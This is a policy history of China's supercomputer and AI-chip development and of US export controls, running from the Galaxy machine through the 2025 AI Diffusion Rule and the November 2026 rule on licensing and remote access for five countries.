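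The Galaxy's clock ticked 20 million times a second, a quarter of the Cray-1's rate. To compensate, the engineers doubled the arithmetic units so that the machine could produce two results per tick, or 40 megaflops, compared with the Cray-1's 160. China's advertised figure of "100 million calculations per second" counted instructions, and the Galaxy needed at least three instructions for each floating-point result. The Galaxy did have a larger memory than the Cray-1, and it ran for an average of 441 hours between failures, compared with the Cray-1's 159.

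The team had meant to make every part in China, but Chinese factories could not supply circuits that were fast enough or circuit-board material that was good enough. Ci told the staff to give up the idea that "every screw must be made in China". The defence science commission set up a purchasing agency, which sent buyers abroad for chips, small computers and other equipment.

COCOM's controls left China's bomb designers with little chance of buying a Cray, so they had to build their own supercomputer, but the weapons programme provided the motive and the money. Si and Feng partly blame the "international blockade" for the Galaxy's slow clock, which suggests that the controls also made the machine worse.

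### The locked glass room

Foreign supervision of China's imported supercomputers was real, but the best-documented early case was rather different from the story often told in China, in which the machine is kept in a locked glass room and foreigners hold the key.

*Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) describes two sales that American officials considered in 1975. Burroughs, an American manufacturer, wanted to sell China a B-7700, which could serve many kinds of users. Washington wanted strict safeguards on site, China would not accept them, and the application failed. The French subsidiary of Control Data, another American company, had a $6.7 million contract to supply a Cyber 172 for offshore oil exploration. That computer was just as sophisticated, but officials worried less about it because it would process only seismic data.

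The Commerce Department still wanted to restrict the Cyber's use for at least three years. Control Data proposed instead to keep a technician at the site for eighteen months, with possible visits afterwards. China agreed in principle but refused to give the technician unrestricted access. The US government approved the sale in October 1976, and the computer arrived in September 1979. The Galaxy project had begun eighteen months before the computer arrived, so resentment at the Cyber's supervision cannot have started it.

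The closest match to the glass room was in Hong Kong, about two years after Britain returned the territory to China. Tech Monitor reported that the Hong Kong Observatory had to keep its new Cray SV1 behind a glass wall, under cameras that ran day and night. Only a few officers with security clearance could use it. Chan Chik-cheung, a senior forecaster who was not one of them, said he could see the computer but not touch it.

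The South China Morning Post's *China supercomputer start-up plays the patriot card* reports that IBM had to station three employees beside a supercomputer it sold in mainland China, to make sure nobody ran nuclear simulations after hours. The popular story may combine several such arrangements.

Most of the American computers that China imported in the late 1990s had no such guards. China agreed to inspections in June 1998, but the US House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers* reports that China treated American requests as non-binding, wanted its own ministry to do the inspections, and allowed none after a machine's first six months in the country. By that November, officials had completed one inspection.

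The committee also reports that in March 1997 a Hong Kong dealer delivered a Sun computer to the "Changsha Science and Technology Institute", which it described as a civilian college. China's trade ministry later said that no such institute existed and that the buyer was a company with military ties. NUDT had been called the Changsha Institute of Technology until 1978, so the computer may well have gone to the builders of the Galaxy. It was back in the United States by November.

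### Galaxy and Dawning in 1998

Washington eased its policy during the 1990s. According to the Wisconsin Project (2017), the United States allowed China to buy more than 11,000 controlled computers, worth $7.7 billion, but effectively denied it the fastest ones until 1993. That November, the United States lifted a ban on one computer sale as part of an effort to improve relations (Whitaker, 1993, *US lifts ban on sale of computer*). The four-tier rule then exempted most civilian sales from licensing, and the House committee estimated that China had received 603 American high-performance computers by late 1998.

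The Commerce Department continued to refuse some sales, rejecting 100 licence applications for high-performance computers going to China between January 1992 and September 1997. The applications averaged about $118,000, far below the price of a top-end supercomputer, so officials were probably objecting to particular buyers more than to exceptional speed.

China kept building its own machines during this period. NUDT finished the Galaxy II in 1992 and the Galaxy III in 1997. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2024) dates the first Dawning computer, built at one of its research centres, to 1993. The Dawning series later became a commercial product under the Sugon brand.

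In 1998 GAO reported that both series were based on US technology and were believed to reach about 2,500 MTOPS each. China had announced 13,000 MTOPS for the latest Galaxy, which US officials could not confirm. The House committee put the same machine at 10,000 MTOPS and said it used Western microprocessors. The committee concluded that China had no real high-performance computer industry, because it could not mass-produce such machines at a reasonable cost and its application software lagged even further behind.

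The committee was investigating China's acquisition of American technology and had reason to emphasise China's dependence, but GAO's view was similar. By these estimates, China was only slightly ahead of India fifteen years after the Galaxy, even with a much larger budget. American officials put India's PARAM at about 2,000 MTOPS.

### First place with American chips

China overtook almost every other country in the next fifteen years, mostly while American processors were easy to buy. In 2001 it had no machines in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers. The ranking is based on a standard test that measures how fast computers solve a very large set of linear equations.

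NUDT's Tianhe-1A took first place in November 2010 and held it for six months. Wyoming Public Media reported that it ran mainly on processors from the American companies Intel and Nvidia, with some Chinese Feiteng chips. NUDT had designed the network that connected them. Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who co-founded the ranking, warned that China had bought a "race car" without enough software to use it well.

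Tianhe-2 led the ranking from June 2013 until 2016. It had 32,000 Intel Xeon processors and 48,000 Intel Xeon Phi accelerators, which are extra chips for heavy arithmetic. *Chinese supercomputers* notes that the operating system, the network and the front-end processors were Chinese. The split between foreign and domestic parts was the same as in PARAM, but Tianhe-2 was far larger.

| Machine | Year | Main processors | Speed |
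|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy | 1983 | Chinese design, partly imported chips | 40 megaflops peak |
| Tianhe-1A | 2010 | Intel and Nvidia | 2.6 petaflops measured |
| Tianhe-2 | 2013 | Intel | 33.9 petaflops measured |
| Sunway TaihuLight | 2016 | Chinese ShenWei | 93 petaflops measured |
| Tianhe-2A | 2018 | Intel, with Chinese accelerators | 61.4 petaflops measured |

A petaflops is a million gigaflops.

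IDA's *China*, an American defence research study, attributes China's progress in supercomputing to three decades of state investment in science and to policies that attracted foreign technology companies. It also finds that Chinese manufacturers, like those in other countries, still depended heavily on American commercial technology.

### The refusal of 2015

NUDT planned to raise Tianhe-2's peak speed to about 100 petaflops with newer Intel accelerators. In February 2015 the Commerce Department put NUDT and three national supercomputing centres on the Entity List because it believed the Tianhe machines were being used for nuclear weapons work. The government refused Intel's application for a licence to ship the chips. The Next Platform argued at the time that Washington was pushing China to develop its own processors and chip factories sooner.

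For Tianhe-2, that prediction was partly right. NUDT replaced the Intel accelerators with its own Matrix-2000 but kept Intel's ordinary processors, and the upgraded Tianhe-2A entered the ranking in 2018 at nearly twice the original speed. But NUDT had presented the Chinese accelerator at a conference in July 2015, only five months after the listing, so its engineers must have started work on it before the listing. The refusal probably made a side project necessary. It also delayed the upgrade by about two years.

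Sunway TaihuLight is weaker evidence for the claim. It took first place in June 2016, sixteen months after the listing, with 40,960 ShenWei SW26010 processors. Each had 260 cores, or separate calculating units, and a peak speed of about 3.06 teraflops, which gives:

40,960 × 3.06 = about 125,000 teraflops, or 125 petaflops.

Designing, testing and manufacturing that many processors of a new type normally takes several years. The ShenWei series dated from 2006, and in 2011 a Chinese team unveiled Sunway BlueLight, a machine with more than 8,000 sixteen-core ShenWei chips. Michigan Public (2011) reported in August of that year that Chinese scientists were working on all-Chinese chips. The SW26010 had about 24 times the peak speed of its 2011 predecessor, which required a great deal of work, but engineers almost certainly did most of that work before the refusal.

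TaihuLight was also not a substitute for the Intel chips. A different organisation built it in a different city, and it would probably have appeared in 2016 even if Intel had received its licence. The refusal may have brought the ShenWei team more money or attention, but there was little time for this to change the processor.

The machine was not entirely Chinese, either. Mellanox, an Israeli company, supplied chips for its network. The machine reached 93 petaflops on the ranking's test, an impressive 74 per cent of its peak, but that test suits such machines unusually well. On a second test, which moves more data for each calculation, it managed 0.37 petaflops, less than the older Tianhe-2's 0.58. Chinese designers had matched the best foreign processors in arithmetic but had economised on memory.

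### After the ranking

American machines retook first place in 2018. By then three Chinese teams were competing to build an exascale computer, which reaches 1,000 petaflops. According to TOP500's *China spills details on exascale prototypes*, NUDT's 512-node prototype reached 3.14 petaflops and probably used a Chinese-designed processor based on the British Arm architecture.

Washington extended its restrictions to the chip designers in April 2021. ITPro's *US limits exports to Chinese supercomputing entities* quotes the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, who called supercomputing vital to "many – perhaps almost all – modern weapons". The new listings covered Phytium, which designed NUDT's Arm chips, and the centre that had designed TaihuLight's processor. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of Phytium's chips, stopped taking orders from Phytium. China could design a competitive processor but,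 in this case, still needed a foreign factory to make it.

China now discloses less about its fastest computers. Dongarra told the South China Morning Post that China might have more supercomputing power than any other country. Ling's *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries* reports his guess that Chinese officials keep quiet because claiming first place might provoke more restrictions. If he is right, the controls have made their own effects harder to measure.

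The LineShine supercomputer, described in 2026, is an exception. Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54 exaflops LineShine supercomputer* says it runs on processors designed by the Chinese company Huawei and has no graphics processors, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. Jon Peddie Research's *China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs* lists 47,000 processors, each with a peak speed of 60.3 teraflops. Their combined peak would be about 2.8 exaflops, so the 1.54 exaflops in the Tom's Hardware title is probably either a measured speed or the speed of part of the machine. El Capitan, the American computer at the top of the ranking, reached 1.8 exaflops.

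LineShine shows that China can build a machine of roughly the fastest class without American processors. However, it doesn't use graphics processors, and computers without them usually need more electricity for the same work.

### Chinese AI chips

AI is a harder test than a single supercomputer because companies need hundreds of thousands of chips. China Telecom, a state-owned operator, says it has an AI supercomputer made entirely of Chinese parts, but Tom's Hardware's *China's first natively built supercomputer goes online* found few details to support the claim.

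Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Its Ascend 910C, which it began selling widely in 2025, performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 990 trillion, and its B200, released in late 2024, performs about 2,250 trillion. Huawei makes up some of the difference by connecting more chips, as C-DAC did with PARAM. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 Ascend 910C chips and has higher peak performance than Nvidia's 72-chip system of the same period, but it uses about four times as much power.

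Huawei's plans did not suggest that the gap in individual chips would close quickly. In September 2025 the company announced the Ascend 950 for 2026, with a peak of 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That is about half the peak of Nvidia's H100, although the Ascend 950 was due to use memory that Huawei designed itself.

Output was the larger problem. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but Huawei's own reported target for 2026, about 600,000 of its 910C chips, was still well below the millions that Nvidia sells.

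Two foreign inputs limited production. SMIC, China's main contract chipmaker, could not buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and come only from the Dutch company ASML. It used older ASML machines and exposed each layer several times, which costs more and ruins more chips. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. South Korean companies dominated its production. When the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart samples of the 910C in 2025, it found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, all made outside mainland China.

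Denial has probably had more effect on China's AI chips than it had on TaihuLight. Chinese AI companies had preferred Nvidia's chips and the software written for them, and restrictions gave them a reason to accept Huawei's. But Chinese policy also favored domestic chips. In the summer of 2025, when Washington again allowed sales of a weakened Nvidia chip, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. The government was protecting its own industry, and would probably have done so to some extent without American controls.

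### What China had that India lacked

India's engineers faced similar restrictions in 1990 and were about as inventive as China's, but they had far less money. TaihuLight alone cost 1.8 billion yuan (about $270 million), more than ten times C-DAC's first budget.

China's programme was also older and more continuous. *"Two Bombs and One Satellite" and Chinese computer* (Xu and Si, 2025) traces state support for computing to a national science plan of the 1950s, after which the nuclear and missile programmes drove the work forward. The institute that built the Galaxy completed its first computer in 1958 and later built both Tianhe machines. The early start did not bring quick success. According to the CIA's *China*, one of the country's best machines in the early 1970s fell between two IBM models of 1961 and 1963.

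From the 1990s, the scale of China's computer industry gave it many more engineers, suppliers and customers than India's small market for parallel computers could support. Chinese buyers bought about 4.5 million personal computers and workstations in 1998. Chinese companies assembled about 60 per cent of these, mostly around imported processors. The largest of these companies, Legend, had grown out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

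China developed its chip industry last. In 1983 it had to import chips for the Galaxy supercomputer, much as India's defence laboratory later had to send its ANUCO design abroad for manufacture. SMIC was founded only in 2000, and it learned to make advanced chips with American, Dutch and Japanese equipment that it was then free to buy. The loose controls of those years are therefore a major reason China can replace some American chips today.

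## AI chip licensing by country, 2025–2026

Chinese companies that cannot import the best American AI chips can often rent them in data centres abroad. Partly for this reason, the United States has extended chip licensing to countries it doesn't regard as adversaries, as it once did with supercomputers. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued limits for most of the world, which nobody enforced. The Trump administration replaced them in November 2026 with a narrower rule that requires licences for chips going to five countries, including Brazil but not India.

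### How TPP works

American officials rate AI chips by total processing performance, or TPP. They take the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, and multiply it by the bit length of the operation, meaning the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives:

990 × 16 = 15,840, or about 15,800.

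The H100 can do roughly twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, but each counts half as much, so the rating stays the same. By the same method, Nvidia's newer B200 rates about 36,000 and Huawei's Ascend 910C about 12,800.

The strictest controls cover any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. They also cover chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their "performance density", roughly the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. The density test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could otherwise combine to match a large one.

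Like MTOPS, the measure used in the 1990s, TPP leaves out memory and the links between chips. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100, although its faster memory makes it better at many AI tasks. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) took some account of memory when it began to consider, case by case, sales to China of chips such as the H200. To qualify for this review, a chip had to have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

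Officials can also add up TPP across many chips, so they could use it to ration a whole country's computing power. A thousand H100s total 15.8 million TPP, whether they are in one building or fifty. In the 1990s, officials rated each computer separately and never limited how many a country could buy.

### Three groups of countries

The Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule a week before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which sets out the rule, required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world but exempted some buyers. Earlier controls had aimed to keep even small numbers of chips from the Chinese military. The bureau now also wanted to control large clusters elsewhere, because training the most advanced AI models takes thousands of chips working together for months. It feared that Chinese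 companies would buy chips through foreign subsidiaries, or that somebody would steal a finished model.

The administration also had a commercial aim. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

The bureau put countries into three groups:

- The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain, Germany and France. Companies based there could generally import chips without a licence once they had certified that they would follow certain conditions.
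- Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bureau kept its existing strict rules for them and would normally refuse a licence.
- Everyone else, including India, Brazil, Malaysia, Israel and Poland.

Licensing depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where its data centre was. A company headquartered in India with a data centre in Germany could not use the exemption for German companies.

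The bureau also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. It would normally refuse licences for exports to companies from the middle group. Those companies could still use American models over the internet, so the bureau was restricting possession of the models more than access to their benefits.

### Buying chips in the middle group

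A buyer in India or Brazil would have had several ways to get chips. The H100 figures in this table come from dividing each limit by 15,840.

| Route | Limit in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Individual licences | 790 million per country for 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| Individual licences, after the government gave security assurances | up to 1,580 million per country for 2025–2027 | 100,000 |
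| Approved "national" data-centre operator | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027, per company in each country | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Approved operator from the allied group | 7% of the company's total computing power in any one country | depends on the company |

The small-order exception was for universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses. The seller had to ship directly to the final owner, not through a distributor, and the buyer had to certify that it was under the annual limit. If thirty companies had each bought the maximum in one year, they would have imported slightly more chips than the national cap allowed over three years. None of these chips would have counted towards the cap, because the bureau counted only licensed chips. The bureau evidently worried more about chips being concentrated in one place than about the national total, since thirty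 separate clusters of 1,700 chips cannot easily train one very large model.

For anything larger, a buyer needed a licence or approved status. The bureau would normally approve licence applications until a country reached its cap and refuse them after that. Applicants had to attach a purchase order, which made it harder to reserve part of the cap for speculative projects.

Every country in the middle group had the same cap, so India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same limit as Iceland. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, also puts the cap at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. But the bureau set it in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power, so the number of chips a country could import would have fallen as chips became more powerful. A country that bought only B200s would have reached the cap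 at about 22,000 chips.

A country could have had more computing power than the national cap, though people often described the cap as the maximum. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that an approved operator had its own allocation, which did not count against the country's. Several such operators could work in one country, and by 2027 each could have had more than six times the national cap.

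To be approved, an operator had to go through a review by several agencies and meet American requirements on ownership, personnel, supply chains and the security of its chips and data. The bureau set operators' allocations about a year behind the clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. An approved Indian company could therefore have built a very large data centre, but the bureau meant to keep it a generation behind the leading American ones.

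American cloud companies had a simpler route, with one approval covering data centres in most of the world. They had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and three-quarters in the allied group as a whole. A company with the equivalent of two million H100s could have placed 140,000 of them in India, nearly three times the national cap. Indian customers could have rented those chips, but an American company would have owned and run them, so the large increase in computing capacity would have given India little sovereign compute.

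### How the middle group responded

India had good reason to expect better, because the United States had made it a close partner for export licensing in 2018. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, lists members of NATO and the European Union in the middle group, along with Israel and Singapore. According to the paper, these countries were left out of the top group because Washington did not think they had adopted export controls on AI chips like its own. The bureau's own criteria were a government's measures against diversion and whether its companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests.

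Under the 2025 rule, US officials mainly asked whether AI chips would stay in India once they arrived, and India's nuclear programme was not the issue. When India had tried to buy a Cray supercomputer, officials had asked whether it would be used to develop bombs and missiles.

The India Electronics and Semiconductor Association said in January 2025 that the cap would meet India's needs in the short term but could delay or shrink data centres with several hundred thousand chips. It was right about Indian companies that failed to win approval, but an approved company's 2027 limit would have been about 320,000 H100s.

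The Indian government pursued the matter through diplomacy. In a joint statement that February, Narendra Modi and Donald Trump promised a plan for building American-origin AI infrastructure in India. Indian officials do not seem to have publicly cited the Cray episode, perhaps because they hoped to negotiate better terms. Poland and other European members of the middle group complained more openly, as did Nvidia and Microsoft.

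### Why the rule was never enforced

Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write another. It argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide for the law firm's clients, also mentions protests from industry and from American partners and allies.

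The rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied. In practice, ordinary civilian buyers in India and Brazil again needed no licence for AI chips, which gave both countries more freedom than the Biden administration had planned.

The United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to the Gulf states since October 2023, when it extended its controls beyond China to other countries it considered risky. The Gulf states negotiated directly with Trump. During his visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, most of them for American companies. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi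 Arabia, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

Even if each GB300 had only the B200's rating, 35,000 of them would total 1.26 billion TPP. One company could therefore receive more in a single approval than the 2025 rule allowed a whole country in individual licences over three years. However, G42 or Humain might have received a similar amount under that rule as an approved operator.

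The deals suited countries that could invest heavily in the United States. Poorer states had less to bargain with, and they no longer had a published allocation that officials would normally approve. This mattered little while most developing countries needed no licence, but it mattered more once Washington started requiring licences for more countries.

In a joint trade statement in February 2026, India and the United States said they would greatly increase trade in technology products, including the graphics processors used in data centres.

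### The rule of November 2026

Trump's replacement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because a presidential order had changed the official term. It covers the same chips as the earlier rules.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but exporters need one to supply a Malaysian or Indian company building there.

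There is no national cap, and the bureau's summary of the rule includes no exception for the five countries like the 2025 one for small orders. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

The bureau also restored the older licence requirements for three of its country groups, which include China, the Gulf states and much of Central Asia. It formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights. But according to Morrison Foerster, it still claims authority worldwide over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. A licence requirement for Brazil therefore applies to an Nvidia chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships directly to São Paulo.

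Chip factories must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless someone shows that it isn't, and the bureau has removed some ways of showing this for designers in places that need a licence. A Brazilian or Malaysian company that designs its own AI chip may therefore have to satisfy American officials before a foreign factory will make it. In the early 1990s, by contrast, India's defence laboratory could send its ANUCO chip abroad for manufacture.

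### Renting computing power

The rule's other main part covers data centres that rent chips to companies from China and other embargoed countries. American law had not stopped this before. The bureau advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company needed a licence to import an H100 but could legally use one in Malaysia.

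The bureau still holds that renting is not an export, and it controls the shipment of the chip instead. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or an embargoed country. The requirement applies to data centres anywhere, including those in India and the allied countries.

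The bureau's limit of 12 million TPP equals the combined rating of about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Nvidia sells its newest chips in racks of 72, so five racks of B200s would exceed the limit. Under the 2025 rule, any company in India or Brazil could have ordered more than twice that amount each year without a licence.

An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing its chips among several buildings, because linked data centres that share work count as one. The bureau is less clear about how officials will count customers, referring in some places to computing power supplied to "an entity" and in others to "companies". If the limit applies to each customer separately, an operator could serve several Chinese companies at just under 12 million TPP each. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how officials add up capacity before the public comment period ends on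 19 January 2027.

The control also applies after delivery. If a data centre in Jakarta imports chips for local customers and later rents a large share of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change. Data centres that were already supplying such companies before the rule appeared have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future imports. Officials will judge applications case by case.

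A case from Indonesia shows the kind of deal the bureau wanted to catch. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought 32 racks holding about 2,300 Nvidia chips for use by INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company. If each chip is counted at the B200's rating, the total is about 83 million TPP, roughly seven times the new limit. The arrangement was legal at the time, and the chips never went to China.

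The bureau exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that online shops and social media companies show their users, because it did not consider them the same kind of threat. Recommender systems run on the same chips as other AI, so the data centre or an American official will have to tell whether a Chinese customer is ranking videos or training a language model. This is probably easier than telling aircraft calculations from missile calculations, a similar difficulty in the Cray years, since training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy on one job for weeks. But a company could use the same cluster for both recommender systems and language models at different times.

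### Why these five countries

The bureau describes the five countries' risk of diversion as "higher-than-normal" in one part of the rule and "unacceptable" in another, but neither phrase makes clear why it chose those countries.

The evidence of chip diversion is strongest for Singapore and Malaysia. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The servers, worth about $390 million, had gone on to Malaysia, and the authorities were trying to find out whether that was their final destination. That July Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or transship American AI chips, so its own government accepted that there was a problem. Bloomberg reported the same month that the US government had drafted restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand.

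A larger case concerns Megaspeed, a company with operations in Singapore and links to China. Johnson (2026) writes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that American policymakers are scrutinising Alice Huang, a Megaspeed associate, as a potential Chinese government asset. Johnson also cites reports that Huang helped broker $12 billion of deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Nobody has publicly proved that they did, but if even a tenth of the chips went there, the loss would be far larger than anything officials feared from a single Cray supercomputer.

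The case for requiring licences for Indonesia seems to rest more on renting than on smuggling. The new limit on rented computing power would cover an arrangement like Indosat's even without a countrywide licence requirement. The bureau may have thought that one control was not enough, or that smugglers would move to Indonesia once exports to Malaysia and Singapore needed licences.

The licence requirement for Brazil is the hardest to explain, because the country is far from the Asian trade routes and has not featured in the main smuggling cases. The most likely reason, according to The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), is a data centre that developers are building at the port of Pecém for TikTok, whose founding company, ByteDance, is Chinese. TikTok mainly uses AI to recommend videos, so much of the project might fall under the exception for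 recommender systems. A licence requirement for all of Brazil covers the project anyway, because a Brazilian developer has to apply whatever its customer plans to do with the chips.

Every Brazilian university and bank now needs a licence for advanced chips, possibly because of one customer's data centre. The US government could have attached a condition to that sale instead. Embraer and the University of São Paulo faced long arguments over their supercomputers in 1990, but officials at least had evidence about those buyers.

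Politics also influenced the timing. The Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), describes the Commerce Department as "scrambling" to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling to China. The government issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, three days before a meeting with Xi Jinping. Trump has often threatened or punished China over technology before such meetings. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security took the unusual step of attributing the writing of its own rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. In 1990 Commerce had argued for supercomputer sales while other agencies resisted, and the announcement suggests that the department may again have been less eager than others in the government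 to impose controls.

### India's position

India is not one of the five, and the older licence requirements that the bureau restored do not cover it either, because they excluded a group of close partners that India joined in 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740*, the general table of country groups, gives India four entries in the columns for partners and members of export control agreements, and Brazil two. An ordinary civilian buyer in India therefore appears to need no licence for an H100 or a B200.

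India's access still has limits. An Indian data centre, like any other, needs a licence if it supplies more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. Organisations on the Entity List, military users and weapons programmes face separate controls. The Commerce Secretary could add India to the list of five without writing an entirely new rule, and the bureau has promised to watch for countries that tolerate evasion. India's status could change quickly if buyers who can no longer use Malaysia turn to India.

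For now, India and Brazil have changed places since the late 1990s:

| Country | Four-tier rule | AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Tier 3 | Middle group | No licence by country |
| Brazil | Tier 2, then tier 1 from 1999 | Middle group | Licence required |
| South Korea | Tier 2 at first | Allied group | No licence by country |
| China | Tier 3 | Embargoed group | Licence required |

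India has still not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and now has a tested nuclear arsenal, while Brazil belongs to the treaty and has no nuclear weapons. The standards that U.S. officials applied to supercomputers in 1990 would therefore favor Brazil over India, the reverse of their current positions. Officials now worry less about what a buyer might build than about whether China might benefit, and India looks like the safer customer by that measure because it has a border dispute with China.

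### Objections and the governments' reactions

Some objections are legal. Morrison Foerster calls several of the bureau's statements about past data-centre deals "contestable". Companies had relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice when they rented chips to Chinese customers, and the bureau is now asking them to get a licence to continue. Johnson points out that the government used an "interim final" procedure, which let it put the rule into force before hearing from the public. A longer consultation might have given buyers time to stockpile chips, but it might also have produced a clearer counting method.

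Others doubt whether the bureau can enforce the rule. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises this concern, along with others about the choice of countries and the cost of compliance. The doubt seems well founded, because data centres and exporters must now investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, and a Chinese company that wants to hide its involvement can rent through a chain of intermediaries. American officials, who in the late 1990s struggled to visit a few dozen computers and learned little from the visits, now have to track hundreds of thousands of chips and the companies using them remotely.

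The exemption for American companies may cause more resentment. It makes sense for enforcement, because the US government can fine companies headquartered in the US or prosecute their managers. But it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors in all five countries. A government that wants domestic companies to own its data centres will find this hard to accept, even if its businesses can rent as much computing power as before.

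The governments were cautious at first. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reports that Singapore was reviewing the rule the day after its release. Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil do not seem to have responded publicly in detail in the first two weeks. They have reason to be careful, since the bureau has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status under American export rules. A government that wants to get off the list may do better by tightening its own controls, as Malaysia began to do in 2025, than by protesting.

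### Comparison with the four tiers

The rules of 2025 and 2026 resemble the four-tier computer rule of 1996 in sorting buyers by country, but they differ in most of their conditions:

| Condition | Four tiers, 1996–2001 | AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 (never enforced) | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | MTOPS of one computer | TPP of chips, added up by buyer, operator and country | TPP of each chip, and the total supplied to companies from embargoed countries |
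| Countries | Four tiers covering the world | Three groups covering the world | Five named countries, plus older lists |
| Limit on quantity | None | National and company caps | None by country; 12 million TPP for companies from embargoed countries |
| Buyers under most suspicion | Military users and weapons programmes | Companies from embargoed countries | Companies from embargoed countries, as owners or as customers |
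| Favoured buyers | Civilian users | Companies from allied countries and approved operators | Companies with American headquarters |
| Changes after delivery | No unlicensed upgrade above the limit | Conditions on resale and renting | New licence if a data centre begins large-scale supply to embargoed companies |
| Checks | Advance notice and visits, from the late 1990s | Certificates, purchase orders and security standards | Customer checks by companies, and reports on exempt sales |
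| Later adjustment | President raised the limits | Published schedule to 2027, with yearly reviews | Commerce Secretary can add countries |

The test of the buyer has probably improved the most. In the 1990s an exporter had to decide whether a customer was civilian or military, which was hard in cases like IBM's upgrades in Bangalore. The newer test depends on where a company is headquartered, which is usually public record. It is also much broader, since a Chinese online shop and a Chinese weapons laboratory count as the same kind of customer unless an exception applies.

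The 2025 rule also dealt with limits becoming outdated better than the repeated MTOPS increases had. The bureau published a schedule under which an approved operator's allocation would grow eightfold in about two years, to stay roughly a year behind the most advanced clusters. It set no such schedule for the national cap, which would have allowed fewer chips each year as they became more powerful. The 2026 limit of 12 million TPP is also fixed. If chips keep improving at their recent pace, a single rack will exceed it within a few years, and the bureau will have to either raise it or require licences for very small rentals.

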